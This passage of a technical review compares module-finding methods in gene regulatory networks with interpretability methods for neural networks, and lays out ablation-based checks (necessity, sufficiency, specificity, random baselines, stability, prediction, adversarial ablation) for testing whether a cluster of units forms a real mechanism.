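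No comparable algorithm exists for models with continuous values. Researchers instead choose the behaviours that interest them and trace each one to the genes responsible, but they can't rule out a more basic division. Verd and colleagues could remove genes region by region because different genes matter in different parts of the embryo. They suggest dividing other systems by time, but this would miss modules that operate simultaneously.

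The definition is also rather loose, since researchers decide which behaviours count as distinguishable. Kadelka, Wheeler and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity of biological systems*, call for clearer definitions, partly to separate modular networks from those that merely have several stable states. Dynamical modules solve the problem of shared genes, but the freedom to choose behaviours makes it harder to say when a network is not modular.

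### When clusters do match functions

Network structure is still useful in many cases. One 25-gene module from the DREAM consensus is associated with height, and independent data link 40 percent of its genes to height or to skeletal growth disorders. The module has two halves, one for collagen fibres and one for elastic fibres, and the proteins that connect the halves in the network also link the two kinds of fibre. The network's links correctly placed *BMP1* in this module, although the gene showed no association with height in the studies used for scoring. Mutations in *BMP1* cause a bone disease that involves short stature.

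Kadelka and colleagues proved a more general connection between structure and behaviour. They define a module as a set of genes, as large as possible, that can all influence one another along directed links. Any influence between two modules therefore runs in only one direction. This makes it possible to work out the behaviour of a whole Boolean network module by module, starting with the modules that receive no input from the others.

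The theorem doesn't help with networks in which every part belongs to the same feedback system. The four gap genes form a single module by this definition. Of 122 published Boolean models that Kadelka and colleagues examined, 113 had at least one module with several genes, but only 30 had more than one such module. Biologists may tend to model one function at a time, which would lower the second number.

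Evolution can also produce clusters that match functions. In 2005 Kashtan and Alon evolved simulated networks towards goals that kept changing but always combined the same subproblems. In one task, a network had to report whether an eight-pixel image contained an object on the left *and* one on the right. The goal then switched to left *or* right. These networks developed modules, while networks with a constant goal usually did not. As Jiménez and colleagues point out, the modules matched the shared subproblems (detecting each object) rather than the goals.

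The evidence that changing goals make networks modular is mixed. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* found that bacteria in changing environments do tend to have more modular networks. But when *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated hosts and parasites with alternating targets, greater modularity did not evolve under any of the settings tested. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes instead that modules evolve because the same genes must produce new patterns of activity without losing old ones, which could happen even when goals don't change.

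Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that a penalty on connections was enough for modular networks to evolve. They evolved networks on the left-and-right task for 25,000 generations with a fixed goal, in 50 runs with the penalty and 50 without it.

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
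| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |

Some networks with low modularity also perform perfectly, so selection for performance alone does not select against them. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that a connection cost also led to modules nested inside larger ones.

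A high $Q$ does not by itself show that a network's clusters perform separate functions, because a cost on connections can create clusters even when the task has no separate functions. As a control, Clune and colleagues evolved networks to detect whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from every input and has no natural division into parts. The connection cost raised modularity on this task too, though less than on the divisible task.

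### What carries over to neural networks

Some of the biologists' difficulties come from poor data. Choobdar and colleagues suspect that many of the weak links in the DREAM networks are noise, and several leading teams benefited from discarding them. Jiménez and colleagues warn that real circuit data have missing and false links. A hybrid circuit and an emergent one can differ so little that one wrong link could lead to the wrong explanation.

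Neural networks largely avoid this problem because their weights are fully known. Researchers also know the strength of each connection, so it matters less that one wiring diagram can support many functions. The advantage is smaller for learned units because a transcoder only approximates the original network, and affinities based on coactivation come from a limited sample of text, so the graph can still contain false links.

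Neural networks are also easier to intervene on. Verd and colleagues needed a carefully fitted model before they could remove genes one region at a time, whereas researchers can ablate any part of a neural network on any input and run the network itself. The gap gene model combines its inputs much as a neuron does, by taking a weighted sum and passing it through a nonlinear function. Positions in the embryo correspond to inputs, and a gene that is needed in only some regions resembles a subcomponent whose causal importance is high on only some inputs. The main obstacle is scale, since 10,000 subcomponents form about 50 million pairs, compared with six pairs for the model's four genes.

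The methods based on feedback don't transfer directly to transformers. Within a single pass, information never returns to an earlier layer, so the definition used by Kadelka and colleagues would make every unit its own module. A single pass also has no attractors for Irons and Monk's algorithm to compare. Researchers might instead look for patterns of causal importance that recur across sets of inputs, but this would resemble clustering by coactivation and share its weaknesses.

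Better data would not remove the disagreement between clustering methods. The DREAM teams all had the same graphs and still found different modules at different scales. Modularity is likely to be only weakly related to function in neural networks too, since $Q$ measures only the density of links. If a neural network's units are grouped with one algorithm at one setting, another reasonable choice would probably give different groups.

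Coactivation and attribution describe the same units in the same model, so they may combine into one affinity better than the DREAM networks did. It is still safer to start by clustering each kind of link separately, as Choobdar and colleagues recommend.

The evolutionary results give only a weak reason to expect modules in neural networks. Ordinary training doesn't penalize the number or length of a network's connections, although researchers can add such a penalty to make networks more clusterable. Language models are trained on many tasks that share subproblems, but the tasks are mixed together rather than presented as a sequence of changing goals, so Kashtan and Alon's results may not apply.

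The problem of overlap carries over most directly, since the output subcomponents of the toy ReLU network are shared just as the gap genes are. DREAM's rules didn't allow overlapping modules, so its results can't show how much is lost by putting each unit in only one group. The emergent circuits also make ablation results harder to interpret. If removing a unit damages two functions, the unit may belong to two separable mechanisms, or both functions may depend on one circuit that can't be split into separate parts.

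## Testing whether a group is a mechanism

Units can end up in the same group because they work together, because their inputs happen to coincide, or because the algorithm had to assign them to some group. Telling these cases apart requires intervening on the network. It makes sense to run six checks in the following order.

| Check | What to do | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the group | The behaviour gets worse | Nothing changes, or the behaviour improves |
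| Sufficiency | Keep only the groups in the proposed circuit | The output stays close to the original | The behaviour disappears |
| Specificity | Remove the group and test unrelated behaviour | Unrelated behaviour survives | Everything gets worse |
| Random groups | Remove many random groups of equal size and activity | Hardly any do as much damage | Many do as much damage |
| Stability | Repeat the work with new seeds and data | A group with the same effects returns | No such group returns |
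| Prediction | Write down the result of a new test before running it | The result matches | The result differs |

### Removing the group

A cluster can fail the necessity check even when it does well on statistical tests. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped attention heads that tended to focus sharply on the same inputs. One of the models was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word-piece through only some of its MLP blocks. After Xu sorted the inputs by route, the clusters matched known types of head better than clusters from random divisions of the inputs, by 3.05 standard deviations. But removing the chosen cluster improved the model's predictions.

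A group can also fail because another part of the network takes over. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a criterion that can expose such backups. The researcher removes the same subset of a circuit from the circuit running alone and from the full model, then compares the scores. If the full model's score drops much less, the model probably contains a substitute that the circuit omits.

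The result may depend on what replaces the missing activations. Researchers use zero, the average over a dataset (mean ablation), or the value from another input (resampling). In the same study of off-by-one addition, zero and mean ablation agreed completely. But *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that resampling gave systematically lower scores than mean ablation for a well-known circuit. This choice doesn't arise for weight subcomponents, which researchers can scale down without substituting an activation.

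### Keeping only the group

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores a circuit $C$ in two ways. If $m$ is the average performance, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every unit ablated, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

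Suppose the full model scores 5, the fully ablated model 1, the circuit alone 4.6, and the model without the circuit 1.4. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

A single group will rarely pass a test alone. A group that represents Texas can't produce "Austin" without the units that lead from a state to its capital. A fair test therefore keeps every group in the proposed circuit, and it should keep only the proposed links between them. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that keeping all the outgoing links of a circuit's units, including links the circuit leaves out, inflated its accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

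Targeted parameter decomposition provides a sufficiency test for a whole task. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the parts of a network that process chosen target data, and leave the rest of each matrix in one undivided remainder:

$$W' = \sum_i m_i\, U_i V_i^\top + m_\Delta\Big(W - \sum_i U_i V_i^\top\Big)$$

On target data, the training procedure weakens the remainder in whatever way does the most damage, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it. On other text, the remainder stays at full strength. The procedure penalizes the number of important subcomponents on both kinds of text, which pushes anything not needed for the target data into the remainder.

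Vigouroux and Sharkey applied this to the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed, targeting CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. It took about 7 percent of the compute of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these subcomponents had a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.6 on CSS (0 would mean identical predictions) and at least 2 on every other language tested. On English text, it tended to predict "the" repeatedly.

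The subcomponents partly pass this test. A divergence of 0.6 is not small, and they were trained to reproduce CSS predictions, although the test used code from a different collection. The 1,638 subcomponents are also one large set covering a whole task, and the test doesn't show how to divide them into mechanisms.

A sufficient submodel can still leave out a duplicate. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy transformer to copy a number using either of two attention layers, and their decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents. To look for similar omissions elsewhere, they searched for subcomponents whose removal hardly affected the full model but clearly damaged the submodel. They found some in the CSS case, but the test works for only a small fraction of subcomponents.

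### Checking what else breaks

A group can score well on both necessity and sufficiency if it contains many of the network's general-purpose parts. Mayner's coactivation clusters, for instance, scored highest on necessity and recovery but disrupted unrelated text more than two of the alternatives did.

Vigouroux and Sharkey give a clear example of sufficiency without specificity. They decomposed a 12-layer model's computation on two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". A decomposition trained on these two lines alone reproduced the outputs, but removing any of its subcomponents badly damaged predictions on other text, because its training had not constrained what the subcomponents did there. The targeted version, which was also trained on ordinary text, found 248 subcomponents, some specific to one line. Removing those specific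 to "np" or "pd" erased that completion, with a divergence below 0.01 on other text.

Many of the CSS subcomponents are also active on other kinds of text, so removing all 1,638 would have worsened predictions there too. The researchers therefore picked out subcomponents that were often active on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such subcomponents worsened predictions on CSS and left predictions on other languages unchanged. A specificity test may therefore have to exclude the members that a group shares with other groups.

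### Random groups of equal size and activity

In an invented example, a clustering algorithm returns a group of 20 subcomponents that seems to close brackets. The model chooses the right bracket on 90 percent of test prompts, but on only 55 percent after a researcher removes the group, so the group passes the necessity check.

The researcher then removes 200 random groups of 20 subcomponents. Accuracy at closing brackets falls by 4 points on average, much less than when the proposed group is removed. This comparison is unfair, though, because the proposed group's members are important on far more inputs than the typical subcomponent. The researcher therefore draws 200 new groups, replacing each member with a subcomponent from the same matrix that is important about equally often and has activations of similar size. Removing these groups lowers accuracy by 33 points on average, and 76 of them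 do at least as much damage as the proposed group. The p-value is (76 + 1)/(200 + 1), or 0.38, so the proposed group fails the test.

The number of random groups limits what this check can show. In the language model OLMo 1B, Xu found a cluster of five heads in the first layer whose removal raised the prediction loss by 1.85. Removing five random sets of heads from that layer, one set at a time, raised it by 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.69. The cluster's effect was 1.83 standard deviations above that average, just over Xu's threshold of 1.8. But with only five random sets, a sixth set chosen the same way would have a one-in-six chance of doing the most damage. The model also got only 1 percent of the test examples right before Xu removed anything. Xu's other tests on ordinary models produced much larger gaps, including one of 36 standard deviations, but Xu attributes that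 figure to random sets that happened to have nearly identical effects.

A researcher needs at least 19 random groups to reach a p-value of 0.05, and many more when testing many clusters, because about 50 of every 1,000 meaningless clusters would pass at that level. A similar comparison works for individual members. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) adds random links to a circuit and compares the effect of removing an original link with that of removing an added one. Original links that matter no more than the added ones are probably unnecessary.

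### Repeating the work with other data and seeds

Counting the members that two groups share can be a misleading measure of stability, as Makou and colleagues show. They extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models, running the extraction three times per model on each of five selections of words, including common words and rare words. The circuits differed in structure, even between repeated runs on the same kind of words, and those for rare words were larger. But links found with only one kind of word also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, the links shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

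The tests could detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different parts. Their procedure separated the two rules. So when two runs return different groups, the researcher should test each group on the other's data before concluding there are two mechanisms.

Learned units already vary between training runs before they are clustered. Bushnaq and colleagues included transcoders and single VPD vectors in their comparison of runs with different random seeds. The table gives the mean cosine similarity between each unit and its best match in another run.

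| What they compared | Mean best match |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, each trained on its own MLP's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on MLP outputs | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the model's final output | 0.35 |
| VPD input vectors ($V$) | 0.52 |
| VPD output vectors ($U$) | 0.48 |
| VPD components after clustering | 0.32 |
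| VPD vectors before training | 0.13 |

The 0.32 for components is less of a drop than it seems, because it should be compared with the 0.28 for whole subcomponents. The cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their input and output vectors. The 0.81 for transcoders doesn't show that they are more accurate. Training on each MLP's output gives them a more tightly defined target, and they could consistently find the same inaccurate substitute for the MLP.

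Some disagreement is harmless. On the output side of the toy ReLU network, for example, only the sum of the subcomponents matters. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that the query and key vectors of an attention layer can also rotate together without changing the model's behaviour. The decomposition also depends on the choice of data. On the "numpy" and "pandas" lines, the full decomposition of the four-layer model uses 1,708 subcomponents and the targeted one uses 77, partly because parts that are always active together on the target data can merge into one. Results were more consistent within the targeted method. Two seeds agreed closely, and 69 of the 77 subcomponents had a strong match when the researchers decomposed the two lines separately.

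Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. Training finds good solutions partly because there are so many of them, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a trained network likewise has many equally good decompositions. If so, there is no unique set of mechanisms to recover, and a researcher can at most show that a grouping is one of several accurate descriptions. A researcher could still test that claim by comparing groups from two runs. Removing either of two matching groups should do the same damage to the same inputs, even if their members differ. If neither the members nor the effects match, the group is probably an artifact of one run.

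### Predicting a new result

If we understand a group, we should be able to predict the result of a test that wasn't used to find it. Vigouroux and Sharkey reasoned that if one subcomponent responds to "numpy" and contributes to "np", and another does the same for "pandas" and "pd", then swapping their output directions should swap the completions. They did this for two pairs of subcomponents in layer 9 of the 12-layer model, one pair in the attention value matrix and one in the MLP output matrix, rescaling the swapped vectors to account for different activation sizes. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in natural code. On most other text, the divergence from the original model stayed below 0.1.

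This is stronger evidence than removal provides, because many kinds of damage could erase "np" but few changes would produce "pd" in its place. The researchers tried only these two pairs, so they didn't pick a success out of many attempts. But memorised abbreviations are an easy case, and the test was on pairs of subcomponents rather than clusters.

A prediction about a very similar input is a much weaker test. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that were enough to predict "her" in "The princess lost her crown". The same six also worked for "The lady lost her crown", but they turned out to be a small part of what the model uses.

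### Searching for the most damaging removal

Ordinary sufficiency tests set everything outside the circuit to a fixed value, usually zero or an average. This can hide parts that the model uses, such as two that cancel each other out. It can also switch off the parts that promote other words, so that a circuit that only promotes "her" will do well on the test.

VPD's adversarial ablation looks for the partial removals that change the output most. Each subcomponent outside the circuit has a strength $r_c$ between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, the search repeats the step

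$$r_c \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(r_c + \eta\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial r_c}\right)$$

where $D$ is the difference from the original output, $\eta$ is the step size, and clipping keeps the strength within its limits. The gradient shows which subcomponents to weaken and which to restore. To save compute during training, VPD keeps the strengths from one batch of text to the next and updates them three times per training step.

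Bushnaq and colleagues selected circuits for "her" with and without this search. The original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

| How they selected the circuit | Subcomponents | Probability with only the circuit | With random strengths outside it | With the most damaging strengths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With adversarial search | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Without it | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

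The small circuit predicts "her" more confidently than the whole model does, which is a sign that something is missing. Random strengths alone didn't solve the problem, since a circuit selected with them had 14 subcomponents and also fell below 0.0005. For the closing bracket in "< u , v >", the adversarial search kept 158 subcomponents, while the ordinary method kept 14.

One result from the bracket case suggests that ordinary ablation misses real parts, though the search that found the larger circuit may still exaggerate its size. Removing the circuit's layer 1 attention output subcomponents from the full model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the 158-part circuit running alone left the probability at about 1, so by that test they would have seemed dispensable. When the researchers removed them and gave the parts outside the circuit adversarial strengths,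 the probability fell to 0.021, close to the full model's result.

Still, the search can be too strict. Suppose 1,000 inactive subcomponents each add either +0.01 or −0.01 to an output score. With random signs, they typically add up to about 0.3 in either direction. A search that keeps the 500 positive ones and removes the rest raises the score by 5, although the network wasn't using any of them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same strengths for a whole batch of text when they evaluate a decomposition, so that it finds systematic faults instead of fitting the noise on one input. That isn't possible with a single prompt, so there they let the search control only the subcomponents that were already important on the prompt, and give the others random strengths. Some of the collapse of the six-part circuit may still be due to noise. The 150-part circuit isn't complete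 either, since its probability fell below the original model's.

### Adding explanations together

The main argument for such a demanding test is that a weaker one would accept a collection of explanations that each cover a single input. A decomposition could have a separate piece for every training input, each built to give the right output on that input alone. Keeping only the relevant piece would reproduce the model perfectly, but the pieces would amount to a lookup table and wouldn't explain how the network works. Such a decomposition fails, as feature splitting does, if the test can restore the unneeded pieces at any strength.

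Now let $S_1$ be the parts needed on input $x_1$, and $S_2$ those needed on $x_2$. If unneeded parts can take any strength without changing the output, then

$$f(x_1\mid S_1)\approx f(x_1\mid S_1\cup S_2), \qquad f(x_2\mid S_2)\approx f(x_2\mid S_1\cup S_2)$$

where $f(x\mid S)$ is the output with only the parts in $S$. On $x_1$, the extra parts from $S_2$ are simply unneeded parts at full strength. The combined set therefore explains both inputs, and a researcher can go on adding inputs until the explanation covers a whole behaviour, and perhaps eventually the network. Without this robustness, two correct explanations may contradict each other once combined.

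The same reasoning covers clusters. If parts $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$ can each take any strength, then so can their sum, because

$$r(\theta_1+\dots+\theta_n) = r\theta_1+\dots+r\theta_n$$

and giving every part the same strength $r$ is one of the combinations already allowed. The reverse doesn't hold for parts that cancel each other out. Anyone can therefore cluster VPD's subcomponents afterwards without losing the guarantee. But a random group of subcomponents has it too, so it provides no evidence that the boundaries of a group are right.

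How much robustness this requires is an open question. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals that someone studying or editing the model is likely to make, on the inputs that person cares about. They aren't sure their own decomposition is robust enough for adding explanations together.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

Bushnaq and colleagues warn that explaining an attribution graph is not the same as explaining the computation. The graph records how strongly one unit influenced another on a particular input, but not the rule that connects them, and nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

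Two neurons that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ have graphs with identical edges when $a$ and $b$ are both 1, because every attribution is 1. If $a$ drops to 0, the first neuron's output falls from 2 to 1 and the second's falls from 1 to 0. For inputs of 0 or 1, the second neuron is active only when both inputs are 1, but its edges don't show this. Attributions can also underestimate an influence that passes through attention, because a head that already gives nearly all its weight to one position barely responds to a small change.

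These nonlinear interactions make a group harder to study in isolation, since what a unit does may depend on units in other groups. The problem is small for subcomponents of the query, key, value and MLP input matrices, because apart from normalisation their activations are sums of earlier contributions. It is larger for the attention output and MLP output matrices, which come after attention and the neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues expect most interactions to stay within small sets, because a network whose unrelated circuits disturbed one another would make more errors. Their interaction scores for the MLP input matrices are consistent with this, but they call the scores crude, and layer 1 had an especially large number of interactions.

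A simple test is to remove two units separately and then together, but whether they appear to interact depends on the scale used to measure the effect. In the bracket example, removing one MLP output subcomponent lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. In probabilities, the joint loss (0.50) is smaller than the sum of the separate losses (0.69), as if the two were partly redundant. In log-probabilities, the joint loss (2.48) is larger than the sum (2.05), as if they reinforced each other. In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of ">" and the probability of everything else, the joint loss (3.22) is almost exactly the sum (3.19). Log-odds are the most natural scale here because contributions to a word's score add up before the model converts scores to probabilities. A report that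 two groups interact should therefore name the scale and check that the interaction isn't produced by that conversion.
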